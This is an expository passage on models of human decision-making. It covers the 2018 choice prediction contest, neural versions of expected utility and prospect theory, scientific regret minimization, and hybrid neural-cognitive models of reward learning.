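A model's equivalent number of observations (ENO) is the number of people whose average choice would predict the population's choice rate as accurately as the model does. It equals S²/d², where S² is the variance between people and d² is the model's squared error in predicting the population rate, each averaged over all problems. The ENO can also be used to combine the model's forecast with observed choices. With an ENO of 23.7 and ten people already observed, the model should get 23.7/33.7 of the weight, about 70%. The ENO depends on the data as well as the model. When people mostly agree, S² is small and even an accurate model has a low ENO, so ENOs are comparable only on the same problems.

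BEAST-GB won with an ENO of 23.7, so someone would have to observe 24 people on a new gamble to predict the next person better than the model does. The best entry without any machine learning, a modified BEAST, came second with 22.7. The winner's MSE was 0.569 against 0.589 for second place, a difference far too small to be reliable on 60 problems. Fourteen entries were not significantly worse than the winner, and nine of those had no learned component. The only entry without any behavioral theory finished 16th and was significantly worse than the winner, although its ENO of 15.2 is still high for a model that contains no psychology.

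The 2018 contest is therefore good evidence for BEAST but only weak evidence for adding machine learning to it. The seven hybrid entries used insights as well as a BEAST forecast, which the organizers take as a sign that both are useful. But the organizers had published a baseline with that design, and several entrants started from it.

### Do the trees need both kinds of input?

After the contest, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues retrained the winner and Psychological Forest without the insights and then without the forecast. Both models predicted the test problems worse each time, in some cases much worse. The team then repeated the procedure on two older contests about simple games. In each game, one player either opts out or lets the other choose how to split the payoffs. The insights were the predictions of seven strategies, such as maximizing the joint payoff or helping whoever gets least.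 The forecast came from each contest's baseline theory, which assumes that players mix these strategies. All the hybrids also received the game's payoffs. The table shows their MSE × 100 on 120 test games.

| Model | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Random forest with the forecast only | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Random forest with the insights only | 0.77 | 0.46 |
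| Random forest with both | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Contest winner | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Both kinds of input also help here, though the hybrid beat the contest's winner for only one of the two players. In Plonsky, Apel and colleagues' results on games, a forest that received the theory's forecast without the insights predicted worse than the forecast alone, probably because 120 training games were too few for the forest to learn to leave a good forecast unchanged. This contradicts their conclusion from gamble data that feeding a theory's forecast to a learning algorithm "is always a good idea".

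### Which theory makes the best input

BEAST was designed for choices with feedback, so Plonsky, Apel and colleagues compared it with older theories on problems with stated odds, using only the first block of choices, made before any feedback. They fitted the older theories to 182 of these problems and used them to predict choices in 48 more. They then gave a random forest each theory's forecast along with the raw description of the gamble.

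| Theory | MSE × 100 alone | MSE × 100 as an input | ENO alone | ENO as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1.00 | 0.92 | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with choice noise | 1.98 | 1.90 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Prospect theory without choice noise | 14.06 | 2.32 | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Decision by sampling | 4.34 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Priority heuristic | 23.78 | 3.75 | 0.57 | 3.72 |

Decision by sampling counts how often an amount or probability beats others that a person sees or remembers. The priority heuristic compares the worst outcomes first, then their odds, then the best outcomes, and stops at the first clear difference. It predicts worse than a single observed person when used alone, but is moderately useful as an input because trees only use a forecast to sort gambles into groups. They could work just as well with one minus the forecast, so a theory that orders gambles sensibly helps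 them even if its predicted rates are far off.

BEAST predicts choices much better than prospect theory, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues credit BEAST's roots in research on learning, and they question the usual assumption that people understand and believe the stated odds. But BEAST also simulates a population in which, as *How Many Mechanisms?* explains, each person has their own noise level, number of imagined outcomes and strength of bias, drawn from a range. The version of prospect theory in the comparison uses one set of parameters for everyone, and letting them vary across people might close part of the gap.

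With choice noise, prospect theory fits these data best with an exponent of 0.91 and a loss aversion λ of 1.14, compared with the 1992 medians of 0.88 and 2.25. The weighting curve, which has a slightly different formula here, gives a 5% chance a weight of about 0.065 instead of 0.13. Under these parameters, a 5% chance of $100 is worth almost exactly $5, compared with $10 under the 1992 parameters. This group of Israeli students shows little of the taste for long shots or the dislike of losses that a reader might have inferred from the older study. A program that inferred what people want from prospect theory's parameters would describe the two groups very differently.

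### Predicting one person

These scores all concern average choice rates, but a program that acts for someone has to predict that person's choices. The 2018 contest had a second track for predicting individuals. For each of 30 participants, the organizers withheld the person's choices on five problems and gave entrants the person's 625 choices on the other 25. Entrants also had the choices that at least 90 other people made on the withheld problems.

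None of the 12 entries beat the simplest baseline, which predicts that each person will do what the others did on average. The baseline's MSE was 9.399, and the winning entry, which used nearly the same method, had an MSE of 9.405. The runner-up used a variant of BEAST for people whose other choices resembled that model's predictions, and the baseline for everyone else. The baseline was unusually strong in this contest because it used the choices of 90 other people in exactly the same situation, data that a program advising someone on a new decision rarely has. Still, no entrant improved on the average even with 625 choices per person, which makes it doubtful that we can learn much about what a particular person wants from the best population model.

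### Larger data sets

The 2025 journal version of the contest paper reports that BEAST-GB outpredicted extensively trained networks and dozens of existing behavioral models on two large data sets. Pretraining on BEAST, by contrast, had almost stopped helping by about 10,000 problems. The difference may arise because BEAST-GB receives the theory's forecast as an input for every prediction, so its trees can keep using the forecast wherever the data support it.

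Some of BEAST-GB's advantage over neural networks may come from the boosted trees rather than from BEAST. In the 2015 data, the random forest's error was less than half that of any neural network with exactly the same inputs. Comparing the same boosted trees with and without BEAST's inputs is a cleaner way to measure the theory's contribution. The journal version also reports that BEAST-GB generalizes well to new experimental settings, which is a separate kind of test.

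### What BEAST explains about the hybrid

The winner, BEAST-GB, has 978 trees with 38 inputs, too many for anyone to read, so Plonsky, Apel and colleagues compare its predictions with those of the original BEAST. The two sets of predictions correlate at 0.963. From this they infer that in almost every case BEAST-GB's predictions depend mainly on the two main mechanisms of BEAST, expected value and the chance of regret.

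Even with a correlation of 0.963, the two models' predictions can still differ substantially. About 7% of the variance in BEAST-GB's predictions is unrelated to BEAST's, and this unrelated part has a standard deviation 27% as large as that of the predictions themselves. In the 2015 test problems, choice rates were typically 28 percentage points away from one half. If the predictions for 2018 are spread about as widely, BEAST-GB typically differs from a rescaled BEAST forecast by around seven points, which is about as large as its typical error of seven to eight points on the test problems.

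BEAST-GB can improve on BEAST only where their predictions differ. BEAST's mechanisms explain the predictions the two models share, but they don't explain the differences that make BEAST-GB more accurate.

Suppose BEAST predicts that 30% of people will take the 5% chance of $100 and the hybrid predicts 40%. BEAST explains the 30%, since most simulated people imagine winning nothing and prefer the sure $5. The extra ten points could come from the equal-odds input, which is +45 for this gamble, and that would suggest that some people mistakenly neglect the odds. They could also come from the difference between the largest outcomes, which is $95 and has no counterpart among BEAST's mechanisms, and that would suggest that some people simply like the thought of a big prize. Both inputs rise with the prize, so the trees can use either one to make the same correction, and which one they use can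 depend on small accidents in the training data.

A high correlation also doesn't single out BEAST as the explanation. A random forest given only the four simple quantities removed about four fifths of the error of guessing 50% in the 2015 data. Any two models that handle expected value properly will therefore agree on most gambles, even if they disagree about why people depart from it. It would be useful to know the correlation between BEAST-GB and a well-fitted prospect theory. If it were also high, the same argument would support an explanation based on loss aversion and distorted probability weights.

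The journal version claims that a theory is a useful anchor "even when the theory alone falters". That favors the design as a predictor but limits the argument from correlation. Where BEAST predicts badly and the hybrid predicts well, their predictions can't agree closely, so BEAST no longer explains the hybrid's. The journal version also reports that BEAST-GB helped its developers improve BEAST itself. Improving BEAST in this way is a more promising route to a readable model, because a theorist who adds a correction has to state which habit it represents, whereas the trees only have to fit the choice rates.

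## Nested comparisons: networks held to the form of a decision theory

The differentiable decision theories of Peterson and colleagues keep a theory's formula and use neural networks to learn only the functions inside it. Comparing a version that makes an assumption with one that drops it shows how much that assumption reduces accuracy.

### From expected value to an unconstrained network

In neural expected utility, a small network takes a payoff as input and returns its utility. For the choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5, the same network converts $100, $0 and $5 into three utilities. The model multiplies each utility by its stated probability, adds up the products for each option, and uses the logistic rule to turn the two totals into a predicted choice rate. If it predicts that 60% of people will take the gamble but only 39% do, training adjusts the network's weights slightly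 to lower the utility of $100 relative to that of $5. Training also adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on thousands of other problems. The design doesn't require the utility curve to flatten or to treat losses differently from gains, so the curve has these features only if they help fit the choices.

Neural prospect theory adds a second network, which converts each stated probability into a decision weight. Two other model classes drop more of the theory. In the table, x_A and p_A list gamble A's payoffs and probabilities, and f and g are ordinary neural networks.

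| Class | Formula | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | V(A) = Σ pᵢxᵢ | Nothing |
| Neural expected utility | V(A) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) | The assumption that every dollar is worth the same |
| Neural prospect theory | V(A) = Σ π(pᵢ)u(xᵢ) | The independence axiom |
| Value-based | V(A) = f(x_A, p_A) | The assumption that each outcome adds its own term |
| Context-dependent | P(A) = g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B) | The transitivity axiom |

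The independence axiom implies that a person who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it if both go ahead one time in ten. Prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters violates this. It values a 60% chance of $100 at 27.3 and a sure $50 at 31.3, so the person takes the $50. If each offer goes ahead one time in ten, the choice is between a 6% chance of $100, valued at 8.3, and a 10% chance of $50, valued at 5.8, so she now prefers the chance of $100. Under expected utility the order can't change, because both values are multiplied by one tenth.

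Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any model that gives each gamble its own value satisfies it. Only the context-dependent network can violate it, because it receives both gambles at once and never assigns either one a value.

Cumulative prospect theory doesn't fit into this sequence. Under the non-cumulative formula, a gamble can be worth more than a sure amount larger than any of its outcomes. For example, if a gamble has ten different prizes between $9 and $10, each with a 10% chance, the 1992 weighting curve gives them weights that add up to 1.86, so the gamble is worth more than a sure $10. Cumulative weights for gains add up to one, which rules this out. Neural cumulative prospect theory therefore can't reproduce everything that neural prospect theory can.

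### What each assumption costs

Peterson and colleagues used the 9,831 choices13k problems that state all the odds and in which participants saw the results of their choices. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They report the MSE and how often a model predicts the majority's choice. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, retrained all the classes with the same network sizes but his own 50 random splits.

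| Model | Majority choice predicted (Peterson and colleagues) | MSE × 100 (Seror) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% | 2.22 |
| Neural cumulative prospect theory | | 2.15 |
| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% | 2.06 |
| Value-based network | | 1.92 |
| Context-dependent network | 84.81% | 1.34 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 1.14 |

Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories, a more readable model, after seeing the other results. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that comparing neural expected utility with neural prospect theory isolates the gain from probability weighting without assuming a particular formula for the weighting. That gain is only 0.15 in Seror's runs. Dropping the separate terms gains another 0.14, and letting the network see both gambles gains another 0.58. So most of what prospect theory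 misses in these data depends on the comparison between the gambles.

The share of majority choices predicted correctly understates the differences between the models. From neural expected utility to the unconstrained network, it rises by only 3.4 percentage points, while the MSE falls by 40%. Expected utility usually predicts which option the majority chooses, and the more flexible models mainly improve the predicted size of that majority.

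Peterson and colleagues use the unconstrained network to estimate how well any theory could do, but Seror reports that boosted decision trees given summary statistics of the gambles reach an MSE of 0.96, well below that of both the network and the mixture. The gap between a theory and the network is therefore a lower bound on what the theory misses.

### What the learned curves look like

The learned utility curve is familiar in that it flattens as amounts grow and has a different shape for losses than for gains. With about a quarter of the data, it already predicts better than any standard utility formula. The learned weighting curve needs about a fifth of the data to do the same. It overweights small and medium probabilities, but much less than earlier studies of prospect theory found.

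Peterson and colleagues attribute the weaker distortion partly to their wider range of problems, since classic studies used a narrow set. Their later results suggest a related explanation. When they allowed two weighting curves, one was a straight line and the other overweighted small probabilities in the classic way. A single curve has to fall somewhere between them. For a 5% chance, a straight line gives a weight of 0.05 and the 1992 curve gives 0.13, so an equal mix gives 0.09. Feedback may also contribute, because participants saw the results of their choices, and in the experiment of Erev and colleagues, people chose the long shot less often after seeing results.

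Cumulative prospect theory predicts better than the non-cumulative version when datasets are about as large as those in earlier experiments, which helps explain its popularity. With thousands of problems, the non-cumulative version predicts better. A likely reason is that the cumulative version's ban on dominated choices is nearly, but not exactly, right. The ban keeps the model from fitting noise when there are few problems, but once there are enough data to estimate the curves without it, it makes predictions worse by ruling out choices that some people make. The reversal is small, though, with a gap of 0.08 in Seror's runs, about as large as the variation from one random split to another.

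Finding such curves may not require networks. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), an automated search over written formulas found a version of prospect theory that predicts 82.4% of majority choices in choices13k, about the same as neural prospect theory's 82.33%. The most accurate formula in that search keeps power curves for money and probability, but compares the two gambles with an asymmetric function that counts only a gamble's advantages. A short formula can apparently capture some of the context effect too.

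### Which features of the other gamble matter

To find out what the unconstrained network was using, Peterson and colleagues returned to the formula of prospect theory and let its curves depend on the problem:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁) π(pᵢ, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ contain selected information about the gambles. Predictions barely improved when c₁ held only the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved markedly when it held the payoffs of both gambles. Letting the weights depend on the probabilities of both gambles added little. So people in these data seem to weigh payoffs by probabilities much as prospect theory says, but the value they place on a payoff depends on the other payoffs available.

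Giving both curves all the information about both gambles did not improve predictions further, although this version includes all the others as special cases. The best model in a larger class can't be worse than the best in a smaller one, but training may fail to find it. Peterson and colleagues suspect that this version had too many parameters. If relaxing an assumption improves accuracy, that is therefore good evidence that the assumption is false, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that it is true.

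Reichman and colleagues describe a more general obstacle. Suppose a buyer wants a car if it has enough of the features she cares about, such as being electric, white or cheap. A model in which each feature either counts or doesn't is easy to understand, but finding one that fits the data is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large problems. A model with arbitrary fractional weights can predict equally well and is easy to find. Researchers may therefore have an accurate predictor long before they can turn it into a theory of the desired form.

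### Scientific regret minimization

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes a method for moving what a network has learned into a simple theory. The method looks for the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from the network's. Theorists usually look for the cases where a theory's predictions differ most from the data, but in a large data set, many of these are cases in which the observed choice rate is off by chance.

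Let y be the observed choice rate in a problem, f the true rate, g the theory's prediction and f̂ the network's. The sampling noise in y has variance σ². On average over problems,

(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

A theorist wants to know (f − g)², the theory's true error. Comparing the theory with the data adds noise, and comparing it with the network adds the network's own errors. The network comparison gives the better estimate when the last two terms of the second line sum to less than σ². The noise can be large. If a choice rate comes from 25 independent choices and the true rate is 50%, σ² is 0.01, or 1.0 on the scale of the table above, which is about half of neural prospect theory's error.

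Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues take it to hold once the network predicts better than the theory. The middle term is a reason to choose the network carefully. Suppose the true rate is 30%, the theory predicts 50%, and the network predicts 40% because its designers pretrained it on the theory's choices. The comparison then shows the theory to be off by 10 points, when it is really off by 20. A network pretrained on BEAST would therefore be poor at revealing BEAST's errors, especially where human data are scarce.

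Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks whom a self-driving car should spare. Their simple theory gives each group of pedestrians a value, which is the sum of a utility for each character plus weights for moral principles:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ counts the characters of type i, and fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 otherwise. At first the model had two principles, which penalized saving a group if the car had to swerve to save it or if the group was crossing illegally.

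The theory's predictions differed most from the data on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did so. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, so the data for this dilemma are probably faulty. The largest differences between the theory's predictions and the network's were more useful. They occurred in dilemmas with a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. Most people saved the human, but the theory often predicted the reverse because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in utility. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favors humans over animals, then further principles and combinations of them over four rounds. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's, and every term of the theory remained readable.

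New experiments confirmed most of the effects they tested. For example, people chose to save a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. Each new effect adds one weight λ to the formula, but Agrawal and colleagues do not interpret them all the same way. They call the preference for humans over animals a moral principle. When there is no crossing signal, people treat a less valued pedestrian in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally, and the researchers suggest that motivated reasoning may be the cause. The fit does not distinguish an effect that might be a value from one that might be a bias.

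Kuperwajs and colleagues have since applied the method to the game 4-in-a-row. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, they trained networks on 82.8 million moves and exposed systematic failures in a model of how people plan ahead. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automate the whole cycle in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, serves as the network. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the theory's code and the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the theory does, then rewrites the code.

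Binz and colleagues tested this on choices between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. They scored the theories with the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. After five rounds, the rewritten theories averaged 80.7 and the best one reached 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Many of the rewritten theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a rule that is easy to understand. But the criterion penalizes only parameters, and a search that tries many formulas can also overfit. A test on new participants would show how much of the improvement is real.

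### The mixture of theories

Peterson and colleagues also looked for the problems where a simple theory fell furthest behind their context-dependent network. One group consisted of dominated gambles, where every outcome of one option beats every outcome of the other. A model that values gambles separately would fail on these. If one option pays $10 for sure and the other $9.90, the two values are almost equal, so the logistic rule predicts nearly an even split, yet hardly anyone would take the $9.90. The other group consisted of pairs that set likely losses against high uncertainty.

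In response, they built a model in which people use different strategies for different problems. The mixture of theories has two utility curves and two weighting curves, and it blends each pair:

u(x) = m u₁(x) + (1 − m) u₂(x)

π(p) = n π₁(p) + (1 − n) π₂(p)

Two networks receive both gambles and return m and n, both between 0 and 1. The model then computes Σ π(pᵢ)u(xᵢ) for each gamble and applies the choice rule as usual. If one gamble dominates the other, the model skips these steps and predicts a fixed rate of choosing the worse option, which it learns from the data. Training fits the curves and the networks together.

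The learned curves are close to the textbook ones. Of the utility curves, u₁ treats gains and losses alike and u₂ shows loss aversion. Of the weighting curves, π₁ leaves probabilities unchanged and π₂ overweights small ones. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the variability of the payoffs best predict which utility curve the model uses. The smallest payoff and the number of losses best predict which weighting curve it uses. A version whose networks receive only the payoffs predicts about as well as the full model.

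The mixture predicts as well as the unconstrained network and needs less data. Its main advantage is that a reader can inspect its parts. The fixed rate for dominated gambles is fairly clearly a model of error, since it is hard to think of a taste that would make $9.90 better than $10. The other parts are harder to classify. A program could treat u₁ and π₁ as what a person wants, and u₂ and π₂ as her biases. It could also treat her loss aversion as a real wish that only some problems bring out. The model fits the data equally well under both readings.

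### Does "the utility function" still name one thing?

In the mixture, a payoff's utility depends on the alternatives. A program that uses the mixture to estimate how much a client dislikes losing $50 gets a different estimate depending on which other gamble she is offered. If the program bases its advice on these estimates, the advice could be circular, favoring A over B, B over C and C over A.

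Some limit on this dependence is necessary, because a utility that can vary freely with the options explains nothing. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) starts from such a model, known as the universal logit, which gives every item x a separate utility u(x | C) in every set of options C:

P(x | C) = exp(u(x | C)) / Σ exp(u(y | C))

Setting u(x | C) to the logarithm of the observed choice rate fits any data perfectly, so this "utility" only restates the choices. The mixture of theories is far more restrictive because all its utility functions lie between two fixed curves. One can reasonably say that the mixture describes two attitudes to money and a rule for switching between them, and that neither curve alone is the person's utility function.

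It is also possible that nobody's utility function changes, because choice rates averaged over people can depend on context even when each person's values do not. Suppose one person ranks three gambles A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each person has fixed values, but two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. Only the context-dependent network could fit these rates.

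Peterson and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 new problems with new participants and found similar results for individuals. They also adjusted the mixture to each person's choices and got an average MSE × 100 of 5.8 on held-out choices, compared with 6.3 for the best standard prospect theory formula. The gain is modest, but it is in predicting individual choices, which is what matters for a program that serves one person. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023) separates the possibilities more directly, using a model with two kinds of choice problem. In this model, some people always use one utility function, others always use another, and a third group switches between them according to the problem. Under the model's assumptions, choices in both kinds of problem are enough to identify the size of each group.

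A more radical answer is that people don't use utility functions for these choices. Seror predicts the choices13k rates with 12 simple rules and no utility curve. One rule compares only the options' worst payoffs, another only the best, and another only the most likely. Between the 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5, the rules for worst and most likely payoffs pick the $5, and the rule for best payoffs picks the gamble. A salience rule follows the most striking difference between payoffs, and others are based on avoiding regret. A learned function of the gambles' features sets each rule's weight, and the predicted rate of choosing an option is the total weight of the rules that favor it.

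This model has an MSE of 1.17, almost the same as the mixture's 1.14. About 54% of its weight goes to two rules, one that always picks the left option and one that always picks the right. Seror interprets them as inattention among online participants, though he warns that they may also absorb other kinds of prediction error. He also reports that the mixture does much worse on data from another experiment. How far the choices13k results generalize is still disputed. *How Many Mechanisms?* applies similar rules to individual people in three sets of lottery choices. For most of them, a few rules account for more of the choices than standard utility models would predict. Salience and regret are among the main rules, and both depend on comparing the gambles. That makes it less likely that context effects come only from averaging.

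Context effects could also come from noise, because the size of η depends on the units of the utility function. If one of the mixture's utility curves is steeper overall than the other, switching between them also changes how noisy the predicted choices are. The variability of the payoffs predicts which curve applies, possibly because choices between widely spread payoffs are harder and therefore noisier.

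### Strategic games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) modeled the effects of context on strategic decisions as changes in the noise in people's choices. They collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. Participants played each game once and got no feedback. To choose well, a player has to guess what the other player will do. Suppose option A pays 40 if the opponent plays C and 10 if she plays D, while option B always pays 20. A player who expects the opponent to choose at random prefers A, which pays 25 on average. If D is better for the opponent, a player who thinks one step further expects her to play D and prefers B.

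Zhu, Peterson and colleagues start from a theory with three parameters: the number of such steps k, the player's choice noise and her aversion to risk. The theory assumes that she expects her opponent to be as noisy as she is, but some later versions add a separate parameter for the noise she expects. They measure accuracy on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for an unconstrained network. The Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose best responses to each other, reaches 22%, and a version of the theory with fixed parameters reaches 82%. When networks set both noise parameters separately for each game, with k fixed at 2, accuracy reaches 96%. Letting k vary too brings it to 97%.

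The noise in a player's own choice matters most. To find out what it depends on, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues related the network's noise values to features of the games, such as the spread of the payoffs and the number of reasoning steps needed, and built an index of complexity. They tested the index on 500 new games with new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on it (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are weak, each accounting for only about 5% of the variation, but they come from response times and reported confidence, which a model of choices alone doesn't use. They give some reason to interpret the differences in noise between games as differences in difficulty, and therefore as error.

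However, the design makes that reading more likely from the start. The utility function has a single risk parameter that stays the same in every game, and all payoffs are gains, so the model can only explain changes between games through beliefs or noise. A version that also let the risk parameter vary might predict equally well, and might attribute some of the same choices to risk preferences.

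## Nested comparisons: replacing parts of a reward-learning model with networks

A newcomer choosing among the cafés near her office isn't told the odds and has to rely on her memory of earlier visits. A model of her choices has to describe both how experience turns into values and how values turn into choices. Peterson and colleagues replaced the curves of prospect theory with neural networks and compared the versions. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the standard theory of learning from rewards.

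### The task and the standard learning rule

Their participants chose among four pictures 150 times in a row and saw after each choice how many points it had won, from 1 to 100. The four average payoffs drifted randomly and independently, so an option that paid 80 early could pay 30 later. Researchers call this a bandit task, after the slot machine. The team recruited people online, drew a new payoff schedule for each person and block, and collected 617,871 valid choices from 862 people.

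The standard model, Q-learning, stores a value Q for each option. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's value part of the way toward the reward r:

Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the exponent α in prospect theory. Suppose a person expects 50 points from an option, wins 70, and has a learning rate of 0.3. The value rises by 0.3 × 20, to 56. If she wins 70 from it again, the value rises to 60.2. Q is therefore a running average in which the latest reward has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that about 0.15. An extension of the logistic rule turns the four values into choice probabilities:

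P(a) = e^(ηQ(a)) / Σ e^(ηQ(b))

The sum runs over all four options, and η again controls how noisy the choices are.

A model with only α and η usually predicts people's choices poorly, so Eckstein and colleagues compared 48 versions with additions from the literature. The best version has six parameters: α, η, a rate at which values fade back to a starting level, the starting level itself, a bonus for repeating the last choice regardless of its reward, and a constant added at each update. They picked this version by its score on the test participants, which gives it a slight advantage in the comparisons with networks.

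### Loosening the model

The hand-built model has a reward module, which updates the values, and an action module, which tracks only the person's last choice. It adds their outputs before applying the choice rule. Each hybrid keeps this division but replaces the equations with small neural networks. The hybrids differ in the information their modules receive.

| Model | What the reward module receives | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
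|---|---|---|
| Best hand-built model | The latest reward and the chosen option's old value | 60.6% |
| Networks in the same architecture | The same two numbers | 60.8% |
| Networks that see the other options | Those two numbers and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Networks with their own memory | The latest reward and the module's own previous internal state | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | No separate module; one network receives the choice, the reward and its own previous state | 68.3% |

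A recurrent network carries its internal state, a list of numbers, from one trial to the next, so it can retain any information about past trials that improves its predictions.

Eckstein and colleagues describe the percentages as the share of choices that a model predicts correctly, but their formula gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the choices people made. Guessing would score 25%. Small differences in this measure compound, so over ten choices the model with memory assigns a person's actual sequence about 3.3 times the probability that the hand-built model does. The scores come from 86 people whose choices the researchers did not use to fit the parameters.

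The networks in the same architecture could have learned almost any rule for combining the old value with the new reward. They learned a nearly linear one, much like Q-learning's, and their predictions were not significantly better. This lack of improvement is stronger evidence than it was in the gamble data, because the same training procedure found better rules when the networks had more information. Q-learning seems to fail in this task mainly because it stores too little information about the past.

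The gap may also come from differences between people, because each model used a single set of parameters for everyone. A recurrent network can use a person's early choices to adjust its later predictions to her, but a model with six fixed parameters can't. Eckstein and colleagues concluded from further analyses that differences between people do not account for their main results, though they accept that such differences may contribute.

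### Opening the fitted modules

To find out what the reward module with memory had learned, Eckstein and colleagues took it out of the fitted model and fed it rewards from 1 to 100 in combination with many internal states. Plotted against the reward, the value forms an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, whose steepness depends on the internal state. This formula illustrates the shape:

value = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(r − 50)))

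When the steepness g is 0.02, a reward of 50 gives a value of 0.50 and a reward of 70 gives 0.60. When g is 0.1, a reward of 50 still gives 0.50 but a reward of 70 gives 0.88, so the same 20 extra points raise the value almost four times as much.

The researchers then ran each participant's choices and rewards through the model, recorded its internal state on every trial, and found the direction in which the state varied most. Moving in this direction changes how steep the curve is. A large reward shifts the state slightly toward a steeper curve, and a small reward shifts it slightly toward a flatter one. Some other directions reflect only the last few rewards, while others reflect the whole history.

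When this component was high, participants were more likely to repeat a choice that had paid well and less likely to repeat one that had paid badly. They also responded faster, which is good evidence that the component reflects something real about the participants, because the model was not trained on response times. To measure how long the memory lasts, Eckstein and colleagues fed the module 150 identical rewards and then switched to a different reward. The earlier rewards affected its output for up to several dozen trials.

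### A "value" that is not an average

Eckstein and colleagues still call the output of this module a Q-value, but it no longer means what it does in the theory. In the memory model, an option's new value depends on the reward it just gave and on the module's internal state, but not on the option's old value. If two people have the same internal state and both win 70 points from an option, the model gives that option the same value for both, even if one expected 50 and the other 90. The internal state still contains something like a running average, but it combines the rewards from all four options and affects how sensitive the person is to rewards in general.

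The module with memory could not, by design, have kept a separate average for each option. Eckstein and colleagues removed the old value from its inputs when they added the memory, and the inputs never show which option produced a reward. The empirical finding is that the model loses no accuracy without these averages, since the unconstrained network had all the information needed to keep them and predicted no better.

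The finding may also depend on the task. Each option's average payoff drifts by about 2.8 points per trial, and each reward differs from that average by about 4 points. An ideal learner who knew this and kept choosing one option would give the latest reward about half the weight, and more if it came after a break from that option. People may rely more on averages of past rewards in tasks where a single reward predicts the next one less well.

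The change in meaning matters when a program reads the stored value as a client's opinion of an option. Under Q-learning, a fall in the value means she now expects less from that option. In the memory model, it may mean that she has become less sensitive to all rewards, while her opinion of the option is unchanged. The module has the same name and place in the architecture in both models, so researchers can only find out what it computes by probing it after fitting.

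Eckstein and colleagues also had each fitted model play the task by itself and compared its choices with people's. After choosing an option twice in a row, people were more likely to choose it again if its reward had risen, say from 40 to 60, than if it had fallen from 80 to 60. Q-learning predicts the reverse, because the earlier 80 raises the option's average reward. Only the models that receive information about the other options or have their own memory reproduced the human pattern.

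This habit looks like an error because the payoffs drift without momentum. A rise doesn't make another rise more likely, and the option that fell from 80 is probably the better one. But some people may enjoy seeing a reward improve. Participants were also paid a flat £12 an hour with no bonus for points, so poor choices didn't reduce their pay. The memory model predicts the habit, but its predictions don't distinguish between these explanations.

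### Networks with a handful of units

Making a network very small is another way to keep it readable. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent networks to individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. In the animal tasks, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than every classical model tested, and about as well as larger networks.

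When there are two options, the state of a one-unit network is a single number that corresponds to the log odds of choosing the first option. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in this number after each kind of trial against its current level. For one monkey, the plots were curved, which suggests that its learning rate depended on how strongly it already preferred an option. In a two-unit network for a monkey, the value of the chosen option drifted toward the value of the other option after an unrewarded choice, whereas in conventional models it drifts toward zero. Adding this drift to a hand-built Q-learning model made it predict better than the conventional version and almost as well as the network.

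Here the idea for the rule came from the network, and the theory that includes the rule remains readable. People's choices are harder to treat this way because the best networks for the human tasks had 5 to 20 units. A 20-dimensional state can't be plotted directly, so Ji-An and colleagues summarized the larger networks with linear regressions. In a four-option drifting bandit with 918 people, they found that a reward sometimes lowers the values of the options a person did not choose. This agrees with the improvement Eckstein and colleagues found when they gave the networks access to the other options.

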